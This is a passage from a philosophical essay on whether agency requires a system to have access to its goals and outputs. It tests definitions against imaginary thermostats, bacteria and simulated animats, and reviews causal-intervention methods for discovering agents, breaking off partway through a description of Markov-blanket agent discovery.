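P(E) high, but P(E | I do not act for E) low.

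If I have promised to cook dinner tonight, I expect there to be a dinner, but I expect none if I stay in bed. The dinner is one of my goals. Tomorrow's sunrise is also likely, but it isn't one of my goals because it doesn't depend on me.

Under this definition, a system has a goal only if it represents the outcome and how that outcome depends on its own actions, so any system that has a goal also has access to it. T1 and T2 have no goals because they have no self-model. T3 predicts the effects of commands it has already sent, but to have a goal it would also need to predict its later commands. T4 has a goal if its forecast of a 20-degree evening depends on its own future heating. The definition therefore requires some ability to predict one's own outputs, but an uncertain estimate is enough, so the limits on perfect self-prediction do not prevent a system from meeting it.

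It is less clear that the definition picks out the right events. T4 can also predict that the fuel tank will be emptier by morning, and only because of its own heating, but emptying the tank is not its goal. The words "to make them happen" might exclude such side effects, but acting to make something happen already means having it as a goal, which is what the definition was supposed to explain. The definition also excludes goals that an agent thinks it is unlikely to achieve. A surgeon who attempts an operation with a one-in-ten chance of success does not think a cure likely, but a cure is still her goal. Requiring only that acting make the event more likely would include her goal, but it would also let in even more side effects. The self-model condition is more convincing as an account of how a system recognises its goals than of what it is to have them.

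### Revising a goal

To revise its goal, a system needs some standard other than the goal itself. If T4 judged every target by how close it came to 20, 20 would always score best. Suppose instead that T4 counts 2 penalty points against a target for each degree below 20, and 10 for each day without fuel before the next delivery. Keeping the room at 20 would use up the fuel two days before the delivery, for a penalty of 20 points. A target of 17 would make the fuel last and has a penalty of only 6, so T4 writes 17 into its register. After the delivery, 20 no longer has a penalty, so T4 changes the target back.

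In Luck and d'Inverno's hierarchy, motivations supply the standard. A motivation such as greed does not describe any state of affairs, but it can give rise to a goal that does, such as robbing a bank. Their example of an autonomous agent is a robot that fits tyres on a production line. When its power runs low, it may replace the goal of fitting tyres with that of recharging, and it may generate a goal of pausing if it is about to overheat. Their companion paper, *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), specifies the process. The agent has a repository of known goals and a function that gives each set of goals a number for how well it would serve the agent's motivations. It finds the set gs with the highest number and adds it to the goals it already has:

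goals′ = goals ∪ gs

The agent can therefore generate only goals that are already in its repository. It may also have no access to what drives the choice, since Luck and d'Inverno describe motivations as governed by "internal inaccessible rules". So a system can have extensive access to its goals without any access to the reasons it has them. Giving it access to its motivations would not solve this problem. T4 could also store its penalties of 2 and 10 points in registers and inspect them, but it would need yet another standard to decide whether 10 was the right number.

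*Subjective functions* (2025) proposes deriving an agent's objectives from a subjective function, a higher-order objective defined in terms of the agent's own features rather than an external task. The paper's example is expected prediction error, which changes as the agent learns because it depends on what the agent currently predicts badly. Such an agent can keep acquiring new objectives without anyone supplying them, although its designers still choose the function that generates them.

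Luck and d'Inverno illustrate the difference between ascribed and revisable goals with a programmer and her program. The program serves goals that are rarely explicit in it, and it can rarely change them without her. She can rewrite the code to give it different goals, and she can change her own when circumstances change. By their definition, both are agents, but only the programmer is autonomous.

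## Whether agency requires access: a definition and its objections

Access to its own goals and outputs is useful to a system, but a system might be an agent without it. To test this, we need a definition that says exactly what access an agent must have. The schema below is a reconstruction from the ideas in the earlier sections, not a definition that any author has published. Relative to a chosen boundary, a system is an agent if

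- it has write access to an output A,
- it has usable access to a goal variable G,
- it has usable access to A, meaning to what it has put out, is putting out or could put out next, and
- its output depends on both G and the information it has about A.

The last condition has to exclude a roundabout kind of dependence. T2, the thermostat that only compares a reading with a stored target, leaves the room warmer after it has been heating, so its past commands affect its later ones through the thermometer. But if we hold the reading fixed, they make no difference. Let o be the current input, and let M be the part of the system's internal state that carries information about its output. The condition holds if, for some inputs and some values of G and M,

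P(A | o, do(G = g)) ≠ P(A | o, do(G = g′))

P(A | o, do(M = m)) ≠ P(A | o, do(M = m′)).

T3 meets this condition because editing its log can change its next command even if the reading stays the same. T2 doesn't meet it, since it has no M to edit.

| System | Write access to an output | Usable goal variable | Access to its output | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, a metal strip | Yes | No | No | No |
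| T2, which stores a target | Yes | Yes, for one comparison | No | No |
| T3, which also logs its commands | Yes | Yes, for one comparison | Yes | Yes |
| T4, which can also change its target | Yes | Yes, for several purposes | Yes | Yes |
| A river | Yes | No | No | No |
| A bacterium | Yes | Probably not | Very little | Probably not |

*A minimalist account of agency in physics*, by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, mentions a river wearing away the rocks along its banks as an agent in the loosest sense of the word. The nearest thing the river has to a target is sea level. If the sea falls, the river slowly cuts its bed down to match, but the sea isn't part of the river.

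Bacteria are harder to classify. *E. coli* swims towards food by changing how its flagella (the filaments that propel it) rotate. No separate part of it seems to hold the goal of finding food. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) point out in *Defining Agency*, it also has no access to its own movement through space. It registers only a concentration that rises and falls as its flagella turn.

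The schema may also count too many systems as agents. Many household thermostats have a dead band. They might turn the heating on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5, and leave it unchanged in between. At 20 degrees the next command therefore depends on the last one, and a single stored bit is enough to satisfy the schema. It is hard to believe that adding a dead band turns a switch into an agent. We could require the system to use its record for prediction, as T3 does, but T3 isn't an obvious agent either. The schema is more plausible as a list of necessary conditions for agency than as a list of sufficient ones.

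### What published definitions require

Barandiaran and colleagues don't require access to goals or outputs. They say an agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, be the source of its activity, and regulate that activity according to its own norms. They illustrate each condition with a case that fails it. A gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual with a need, but the mother is the source of the activity that meets it. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor doesn't serve any norm.

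A system can be the source of an activity without supplying all the energy or controlling every moment. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver's own muscles changed the conditions of her interaction with the world, from standing on rock to falling freely. Similarly, a gliding bird relies mostly on the wind and makes small adjustments.

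The full definition rests on a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other process in the network and supports at least one other, and each would run down in isolation. The network's norms are whatever it needs to keep going, and the network is an agent if it adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. A bacterium meets this definition, but T3 does not, because its parts last just as well when it is not in use and a designer set its target. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the agent is in, acts on the agent as an external constraint. T3's register fits that description. Their definition and the schema therefore classify the bacterium and T3 in opposite ways.

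Access to outputs, without any mention of goals, is central to a hierarchy that Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. In a Class I system the response R follows the input I, apart from scaling and noise. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation f, which may draw on memory. In a Class III system, the response also changes the transformation:

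R_t = f_t(I_t) + noise

f_{t+1} = U(f_t, R_t)

where U is the updating rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, and that belonging to Class III is not enough to make a system one. This is a stronger requirement than the schema's, because the output has to change how the system responds to future inputs. T3 consults its log but always applies the same rule, so it fails.

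Their simulated example is built on a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. An ordinary memristor is in Class II. Kagan and colleagues add slow adjustments to its sensitivity and offset, and its response to the same repeating signal then drifts from cycle to cycle. In their equations, though, the adjustments follow running averages of the component's internal state, not its output, so the example has access to its own activity, which is close to output access but not quite the same.

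It can also be unclear which class a system is in. T4's heating uses fuel, and when the fuel runs low, T4 writes 17 into its register. If the register is part of the rule, T4's outputs have changed the rule and T4 is in Class III. But one could also say the rule has always been to compare the reading with whatever the register holds. Then the register is memory, and T4 is in Class II. Kagan and colleagues themselves list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

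In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) consider a system's access to its own state. An agent must compress the details of its state into a few summary variables, and these must then constrain the details. A bacterium meets both conditions because the level of a signalling protein summarises chemical information and controls the flagella. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a short list of numbers, fails the second condition because those numbers don't regulate the network. The Watt governor, which uses spinning arms to control a steam engine, fails the first. The angle of its arms constrains the valve, but Horibe and Suzuki find no compression of information in it.

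According to Horibe and Suzuki, large language models compress the text they have processed into internal states, and those states constrain what the models produce. Horibe and Suzuki still deny that the models are agents, because developers optimised them for an external objective, whereas a bacterium's organisation serves its own upkeep. So agency on this account depends on where the goal came from, not on whether the system can use it.

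Their best evidence for the difference is that *E. coli* reduces the activity of its respiration genes when the temperature rises, and in its normal surroundings a rise in temperature tends to come before oxygen runs out. When experimenters reversed the correlation, the link weakened as the bacteria evolved. But the population changed over generations, and no single bacterium chose the change. A more basic problem is that an employee who pursues a goal her employer gave her is still acting. The origin of a goal seems to matter more to autonomy, in Luck and d'Inverno's sense of generating one's own goals, than to agency.

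The most demanding of these proposals is about changing goals. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent-determinism", in which the agent itself initiates its acts. They model the last level with two laws. In simplified form, x is the system's physical state and c is a code that specifies the relation the system should bring about:

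x_{t+1} = p(x_t, error(c_t, x_t))

c_{t+1} = P(c_t, w_t)

Here w stands for other influences on the code. For example, a controller might heat a bedroom and a kitchen. One code sets the goal of making the two rooms equally warm, and another sets the goal of keeping the bedroom three degrees cooler than the kitchen. The law p acts to reduce the error under whichever code is in force, while P determines when the code changes. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the "I" that starts an action.

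The arrangement requires write access to the goal from inside, but little read access. P could change the code on a fixed timetable without using any information about the current goal. It is also doubtful that there are two independent laws. Any machine has to store c somewhere, and if we count that store as part of the physical state, one larger law covers everything. Ohmura and colleagues get a second law by leaving c out of x. The arrangement still usefully separates a part that sets targets from a part that meets them, but T4 already has that separation.

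### The argument from reasons

None of these definitions requires access to both goals and outputs, so the schema needs its own argument. One can be built from the standard theory of action, which explains actions by the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. Agents act for reasons.
2. A reason can move a system only if it is available to that system.
3. A reason for acting includes a goal and an output that would serve it.
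4. So agents have access to their goals and outputs.

The argument works only if its two claims, that every agent acts for reasons and that those reasons must be available to the agent, are both true in the same sense of "reason". If a reason is anything that explains why a behaviour makes sense, as with the cuckoo chick's shove, then even very simple agents act for reasons, but those reasons needn't be available to them. If a reason is a consideration that the agent acts on, it has to be available, but then it's no longer obvious that every agent acts for reasons.

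Even if we stick with considerations the agent acts on, people can be moved by things they cannot use in their thinking. A woman might always cross the road before reaching a certain house because a dog frightened her there when she was three, although she has forgotten the dog. The fright explains what she does, but most people would hesitate to call it her reason. If they are right to hesitate, the link between reasons and availability is close to being true by definition. The woman is still acting when she crosses the road.

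Ohmura and colleagues raise a different worry: they question whether reasons cause anything. If beliefs and desires merely accompany activity in the brain, they add nothing to what that activity causes. Ohmura and colleagues try to solve this problem with their two laws, but the schema doesn't have to solve it, because it only requires that changing the physical state that carries the goal would change the output. Writing 18 into T4's register changes T4's output whether we call the cause a desire or a voltage.

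The claim that a reason includes a goal is open to doubt. Suppose someone takes an umbrella because it's raining. She wants to stay dry, but she may not think about that, and if you asked for her reason, she would say it was the rain. Her desire still makes the rain relevant. T2's target similarly makes a reading of 19 degrees a cue to heat. So acting on considerations may require a goal that shapes what counts as a consideration, but not much access to that goal.

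An output figures in a reason as an option. If I turn on the heater because that would warm the room, I need to know what I could do and what would follow, but I don't need a record of what I did an hour ago. The argument therefore supports access to possible outputs, but not T3's log. The case for the log is practical, since the heating controller with the open window drew better conclusions from a cold room when it had a record of what it had just done.

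The argument makes it plausible that anything that weighs its options in light of its aims has access to both. People often do this, and perhaps some animals do too. But the argument applies to all agents only if all agents weigh options, and the bacterium is the obvious reason to doubt that they do.

### Bacteria and habits

A defender of the schema can say that the bacterium behaves in a goal-directed way but isn't an agent. This is partly a decision about how to use a word, but the alternatives have problems too. Barzegar and colleagues count anything as an agent if it organises information about its environment into a model and uses the model in later interactions. Even a system of four electrons might qualify. Their scale includes feedback on the system's own activity only at a higher level. A biologist and an engineer could agree about everything that happens inside a bacterium and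 still disagree about where on such a scale agency begins.

The two approaches explain different things, so their disagreement isn't only verbal. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain why poison is bad for a bacterium, whereas nothing is good or bad for T3. The schema explains why someone can redirect T3 by changing one number and mislead it by falsifying its log. Neither has an easy equivalent in the bacterium. Animals with complex brains have both properties, which may be why the single word "agent" seemed enough. If "agent" covers everything biologists now use it for, access isn't necessary for agency. Access is more defensible as a requirement for the narrower kind of agency that involves choosing means to an end and keeping track of the results.

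Habits raise a similar difficulty within a single person. A driver means to stop at the chemist's on the way home, but takes her usual turning and ends up at home. She drove competently, but her plan had no effect on where she went. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) would not count taking the usual turning as goal-directed, since it distinguishes goal-directed from habitual behaviour by the ability to act towards an objective. It also requires an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes and to adapt when that relationship changes.

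The schema, however, applies to systems rather than to each of their actions. Access is a readiness to use something, so the driver had access to her plan even while she wasn't using it. If a passenger had said "chemist", she would have turned round. A system made up entirely of habits that no reminder could interrupt would fail the schema. That seems reasonable, because such a system would continue a habit even after it had stopped serving any purpose.

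### Does access need someone to have it?

Talk of access suggests a little person inside the system who reads the register. That reader would need access to what it reads, which would require another reader inside it, and so on without end. Ohmura and colleagues find a similar regress when they look for the start of an action. Muscles move because motor neurons fire, and those neurons fire because of activity in the motor cortex. It's hard to say where in the brain to stop, but they stop at the law that changes the code.

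For access, the regress is simpler to avoid, because usable access is defined only by what a system's parts can do with a variable. In T3, a circuit reads the log and lowers the heating time. The circuit doesn't have to know that it is consulting a log or have goals of its own. T3 also doesn't need a record of consulting the log, because the schema covers only outputs that cross the boundary. The regress begins only if whatever does the accessing must itself be an agent.

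This reply works because simple mechanisms can provide access, so the thermostat with a dead band also meets the definition. Anyone who wants access to mean that a subject is aware of a goal and understands it as their own will need another answer to the regress.

### Prediction without access

A follower of Dennett's intentional stance can object that the access requirement is unnecessary, because we can use the stance to predict T1's behavior even though T1 stores no target.

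Ohmura and colleagues answer that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining its causes, and that the verdict can vary with how much agency the observer initially assumed. Kagan and colleagues add that what a system does on one occasion may not show what it can do, since even the best poker player can lose with bad cards. A follower of Dennett can accept most of this, because the stance has to succeed across many circumstances, including hands the player was never dealt, but does not have to reveal the mechanism.

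Even so, a follower of Dennett has reason to care what is stored where. T2's corruptible register was one example. T3's log is another, since someone who knows about it can predict what will happen if a technician wipes it. Knowing what a system has access to allows further predictions about tampering, repair and failure. The objection shows that one can use the word "agent" without caring about access, but that is no reason to ignore those predictions.

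### Where the boundary falls

The schema defines agency relative to a boundary, and we may seem free to choose that boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem affects agency as a whole. It lists four marks of agency, based largely on Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that each depends on an arbitrary choice.

- An agent must be an individual, but there are usually several plausible places to draw its boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity.
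- It must be the source of its actions, but whether a causal model contains such a source depends on which variables the modeller put in.
- It must have a goal, but every behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, any behaviour at all is optimal. We need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.
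- It must adapt, but a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call the set of four choices a reference frame and conclude that a system has agency only relative to such a frame. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

Some of this argument has less force against the schema. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour doesn't determine the reward when nobody intervenes, and one can intervene on the schema's goal variable. Supposing that T2 gets zero reward for everything gives us no reason to expect its room to settle near 18 after someone writes 18 in the register. A rock has no part like this register. The tester still has to decide which interventions to allow, but that choice is much narrower than a free choice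 among all possible goals. The argument about adaptation applies to Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy, as the two ways of classifying T4 illustrate, but the schema doesn't mention adaptation.

The schema requires a choice of boundary between agent and environment, and that choice affects more than labels. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a learning system that first processes its input. We can count this processing step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the value of the best action in a given state generally depends on which we choose. For example, suppose that heating is worth 4 points when the room is at 18.6 degrees and 0 points when it is at 19.4, and that a rounding step turns both readings into 19. If we count the rounding as part of the controller, its environment has two states, in which heating is worth 4 and 0 points.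 If we keep the same hardware but count the rounding as part of the environment, the controller faces a single state, "19", in which heating is worth 2 points on average when the two temperatures are equally common.

Memory has the same problem. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind.

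Suppose that Otto also uses the notebook to record plans ("see my sister on Sunday") and things he has done ("took the pill at eight"). If his boundary is his skin, writing a plan is an output and reading it is an input, and he learns about his goal from the page as he might from a letter. If the boundary includes the notebook, the page holds the goal and writing the plan is an internal event. A nurse who changes "sister" to "brother" has misinformed Otto on the narrow boundary and changed his goal on the wide one.

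With simpler systems, whether the schema is satisfied can depend on which parts we count as the system. If T3's log is on a server in another building, the server and the device on the wall together satisfy the schema, but the device alone doesn't. The log now reaches the device as an input, and once we hold its inputs fixed, its past commands make no difference.

The answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary, but it isn't a matter of taste. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train going at 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, and we can calculate either from the other. Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. But once someone has fixed a boundary, it isn't up to them whether the system inside has access to its outputs. We can also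 translate between boundaries to some extent. When we widen the boundary to include the notebook, Otto's outputs to it and inputs from it become changes in his internal state. Similarly, *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agenthood relative to how one describes a system and over what period, but denies that this is an arbitrary observer effect and compares systems only when those choices match.

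What a system does also supports some boundaries better than others. Barandiaran and colleagues think there must be some that don't depend on an observer. Otherwise an agent would need an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, and that observer, being an agent too, would need another. Their network of processes is meant to end this regress, because processes that keep one another going belong together whether or not anyone observes them. The criterion gives sensible answers in some cases. A boundary wide enough to include the sea would give the river a goal variable of sorts, but the sea would still be there if the river dried up, so the two don't form a network of the required kind.

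A statistical boundary would not serve the same purpose. One popular candidate is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that such blankets only redescribe, in probabilistic terms, dependencies that a living system's organisation has already created.

But thermostats have no self-sustaining organisation, so this criterion gives them no boundary. For artefacts we have to use how closely the parts work together instead. If the server answers T3 instantly and almost never fails, predictions based on the wider system will be good. If the connection is down one day in three, the device will behave like T2 on those days, and it makes more sense to treat the log as an outside source. Clark and Chalmers set similar conditions for Otto's notebook. He always has it with him, can consult it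 easily and trusts what he finds there. A telephone directory that he opens once a year wouldn't qualify.

There may still be more than one well-supported boundary. Barzegar and colleagues give the example of ants, which can count as agents individually or as a colony. When an ant leaves a scent trail, the trail is an output of the ant and an internal signal of the colony. The colony could then have a record of where the ant had walked, in a trail that other ants can follow, even if the ant itself had none.

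## Detecting agents by intervention

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To look for an agent, one changes what a system's actions lead to and checks whether its behaviour changes too. For example, if someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a person sitting there will soon stop switching it on.

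Their example of a non-agent is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, even though someone looking only at the water could describe it as trying to stop the flow. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is different, because it would probably choose another price if its customers cared more about cost and it found out. The definition therefore depends on access, since a system can't adapt to new consequences if no information about them reaches it.

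### Mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable in a causal model with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

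The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice D, its new position X, and U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. D affects X, and X affects U. The mechanism variables use the same letters with a tilde. D̃ is the rule by which the mouse chooses, X̃ is the iciness of the floor (the value of p), and Ũ is where the cheese tends to be (the value of q).

A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

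pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but p falls to 0.25, because it will then probably slip to the right.

The mouse could learn about such changes by practice. Kenton and colleagues imagine an experimenter who repeatedly puts it in the same three squares, while it learns only from earlier rounds. To change a mechanism, the experimenter alters p or q in every round and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. To change an ordinary variable, she interferes in a single round once the behaviour has settled, for instance by carrying the mouse to the left-hand square, so the mouse has no chance to adapt its policy.

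### From experiments to decisions and utilities

The first of their algorithms turns the results of interventions into a causal graph.

1. Choose two variables, W and V, and hold all the others fixed.
2. Set W to different values. If this changes the distribution of V for any setting of the other variables, draw an arrow from W to V.
3. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
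4. Label an arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another Ṽ as "terminal" if it passes two tests. Ṽ must still respond to W̃ after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else, and it must no longer respond once she has stopped V from affecting anything else.

In the mouse's case, the second and third steps produce arrows from both X̃ and Ũ to D̃, because the mouse changes its rule when either the ice or the cheese changes. The fourth step separates the mouse's goal from what is only a means to it. If the cheese turns up equally often wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from X̃ is not terminal. The arrow from Ũ passes the first test because U has no effects in the model to remove. It passes the second because a mouse whose choice no longer affects its position has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese.

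The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the ordinary variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility (an outcome that matters for its own sake) if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. So D is the mouse's decision, U is its utility and X is neither. Changing the width of the pipe does not change the rock's size, so in that case there is no arrow and no decision.

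Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together label everything correctly under certain assumptions. Agents must always choose the best available policy and break ties the same way every time, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Imposing such rules is easier in a computer simulation than with a real mouse. The second algorithm makes mistakes in some cases with more than one agent. If a robot and the person it helps share a utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices benefit it only by changing how someone else behaves.

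The utility U is an outcome in the world, not a part of the mouse. Moving the cheese changes how the mouse can achieve its goal but leaves the goal alone, whereas the retargeting test changes a part that may store a system's goal. A positive result from moving the cheese therefore shows which outcome the behaviour serves, but not whether the mouse stores that outcome anywhere or could use it for anything else.

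The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a policy. Ryan Carey raised this problem in a comment on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, which introduced the paper. He wrote that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that physical systems don't come divided that way. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who worked on the paper, replied that people would have evolved a different reflex under other conditions, so he attributed the decision to evolution.

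### Adaptation in training and in operation

Everitt answers that the reflex is part of an agent that also includes the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if someone rewires its heater to cool the room. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

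The same test excludes all four imaginary thermostats. When the room is too cold, T2 switches on the rewired heater, the room gets colder, and T2 leaves the heater on. T3 does no better if its forecasts use a fixed assumption that the heater warms the room, and T4's ability to change its target doesn't help unless it can also learn what the heater now does. The access-based schema counted T3 and T4 as agents because it requires a system to use information about its goals and outputs, but not to learn new effects of those outputs.

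Many machine-learning systems resemble the thermostat in this respect. In reinforcement learning, developers often freeze the policy when training ends. Kenton and colleagues say the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally isn't, because the policy would behave differently only after retraining in a changed environment.

What a positive result shows about access depends on whether the system changed through retraining or while running. Suppose a controller learned in training to switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, and developers retrain it with the rewired heater until it learns to leave the heater off. The rewards carry information about the new consequences into the training process, which changes the controller's settings. The finished controller has a new fixed response, but it may have no more information about what the heater does than it had before.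 If a controller changes its behaviour while it is running, and nobody has adjusted it, then information about the new consequences must have reached the running system.

The finished graph may not show which of these happened. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues derive a mechanism graph from a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The graph first contains two rounds, and the policy in the second depends on the machine the program chose in the first and what that machine paid. They then remove the first round's choice and payout and merge the two rounds, which leaves a direct arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy. To learn from a payout, the program had to connect it with the machine it had chosen, but the merged graph no longer shows this use of its own past output.

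Learning new consequences by trial and error usually requires some access to one's outputs. A controller that detects that the room is colder than before will learn little about the heater unless it can tell whether the heater was on. But a very simple device could reverse its switching rule whenever the room had been too cold for an hour, and so soon settle on the right rule after a rewiring without any log of its commands. A person can also be told about the change. Adaptation during operation is therefore good evidence that a system has access to some information about consequences, but only suggestive evidence that it keeps track of what it did.

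In a later post from the same line of research, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system adapts by intervening on mechanisms over different timescales, with the experimenter varying how long she waits. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat within a minute, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. They also suggest measuring how well an adaptation works by comparing performance with and without the intervention.

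If the controller's behaviour changes an hour after the rewiring, the experimenter can repeat the test with its memory frozen. If the controller then fails to adapt, the information about the rewiring probably passed through its memory before affecting its behaviour. The experimenter should also check that no engineer sent the controller an update during that hour.

Language models complicate the distinction between frozen and adaptive systems. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach a language model some things in the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. If a user writes in the prompt that the command "on" now cools the room, the model may use the command correctly although its weights have not changed. Its policy is the same as before if "policy" means a function of everything the model has received so far, but different if it means a rule that connects the current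 temperature to a command. Under either definition, the model received the information during operation, so it is clearer whether the model had access to that information than whether its policy changed.

Information can also reach a policy during training by a route its designers did not intend. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed content recommender that is rewarded for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. This design was meant to remove any incentive to change those opinions. But developers might build the user model from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations. A change in how recommendations influence people would then change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. In their experiment, this would appear as a path from the rule governing people's opinions to the recommender's policy, even though nobody gave the recommender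 direct information about how opinions change.

The experiment can also locate the part of a system that receives the information. In an actor–critic system, a critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and an actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. If an experimenter changes the effects of the actions, the critic's rule changes, but the actor's rule changes only if the critic's does. The second algorithm therefore finds two agents, and the actor has access to consequences only through the critic. With fewer variables in the model, the algorithm finds a single agent, which is another case of the frame-dependence of agency.

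### Tracing an action to its causes

The methods so far concern how a policy would change. One can also ask what caused a particular action, and how much of the cause lay inside the system. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied this in simulated creatures called animats. They used a method that Larissa Albantakis and colleagues published the same year for analysing actual causation, meaning what caused what on a given occasion.

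The method starts from an event, such as a motor being on, and works out how much more probable the event makes each possible earlier state of the parts that feed into it. Suppose that a motor comes on only if a sensor and a memory node are both on, and that all four combinations of the two are equally likely beforehand. If the motor is on, the probability that both were on rises from 1/4 to 1, so the causal strength is

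log₂(1 / (1/4)) = 2 bits.

For the sensor alone, the probability rises from 1/2 to 1, which gives 1 bit. The actual cause is the combination with the greatest strength, so here it includes the memory node. When the event involves several parts, such as the joint state of two motors, the method counts only the information that the whole provides beyond its parts.

Each animat had a brain of up to eight on/off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes that could connect the others or store information. Blocks fell diagonally through a 35-by-16 grid, and the animat moved left or right along the bottom to catch blocks of certain sizes and avoid the rest. Juel and colleagues ran the simulation under three conditions.

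- In the baseline condition, animats had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.
- In the one-sensor condition, they had the same task but only the left sensor.
- In the hard-task condition, they had two sensors and had to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3.

For each condition, 50 populations of 100 animats evolved separately for 30,000 generations. More successful animats were more likely to pass on their genomes, which specified the wiring of their brains. Some memory was useful in every condition, because an animat had to compare readings over time to tell which way a block was moving.

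In one transition, an animat moved right with its first motor off and its second on. One sensor and one hidden node caused the first motor's state, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other hidden nodes caused the second motor's state, with a strength of 0.415 bits. They also caused the joint state of the motors, which added another 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divide each figure equally among the nodes in the cause, which assigns about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits to hidden nodes. The other sensor connected directly to both motors but was not among the causes of this move, although it was when the same animat moved right again 17 steps later.

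Juel and colleagues then looked for the causes of those causes, and so on, until only sensors remained or they had gone back 15 steps. They expected harder conditions to produce more activity inside the animat before each action. As expected, the chains of causes were stronger and lasted longer in both harder conditions than in the baseline. Only the one-sensor animats had a larger share of hidden nodes in their chains. They seem to have made up for the missing sensor with memory, whereas the hard-task animats used both their sensors and their hidden nodes more.

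The number of connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, so a wiring diagram would not have shown everything that the causal analysis did. Only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations reached a success rate of 80 per cent, compared with 49 in the baseline and 48 in the hard task, and the main comparisons use only those 11. This is reasonable for studying what success requires with one sensor, but it leaves out most of the one-sensor populations.

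The analysis shows that an animat used stored information on a particular occasion. It is poor evidence that the animat had access to its outputs, because the simulation switched both motors off before each update, so they could not pass their states back to the rest of the brain. An action can therefore have mostly internal causes even if the system has no direct record of its commands. The analysis also doesn't test for a goal variable. Evolution selected the animats for catching the right blocks, and that goal may exist only in their wiring. Juel and colleagues also leave open whether the causes of an action's causes are themselves causes of the action. This question is disputed, and the interpretation of the longer causal chains depends on it.

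### Finding a boundary in recorded data

Juel and colleagues knew in advance which nodes made up each animat. They point out that a fundamental account of agency would also need a way to find that set of nodes within a larger network. Unsupervised agent discovery is an attempt to find agents in a time series, a record of many variables over time, without labels that show which variables belong together.

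It looks for an approximate Markov blanket. The method divides the variables into sensory ones S, through which the outside affects the agent, active ones A, through which the agent affects the outside, internal ones N, and external ones E. If the division is right, someone who knows the present values of N, S and A should learn almost nothing about the agent's next internal state from what happens next outside. In terms of conditional mutual information, which measures what two things reveal about each other once one already knows a third, the requirement is

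I(N_{t+1}; E_{t+1} | N_t, S_t, A_t) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small amount of leakage. Some leakage is unavoidable, since real boundaries are never perfectly tight. The program carries out the following steps.

1. Discard variables that show too little activity.
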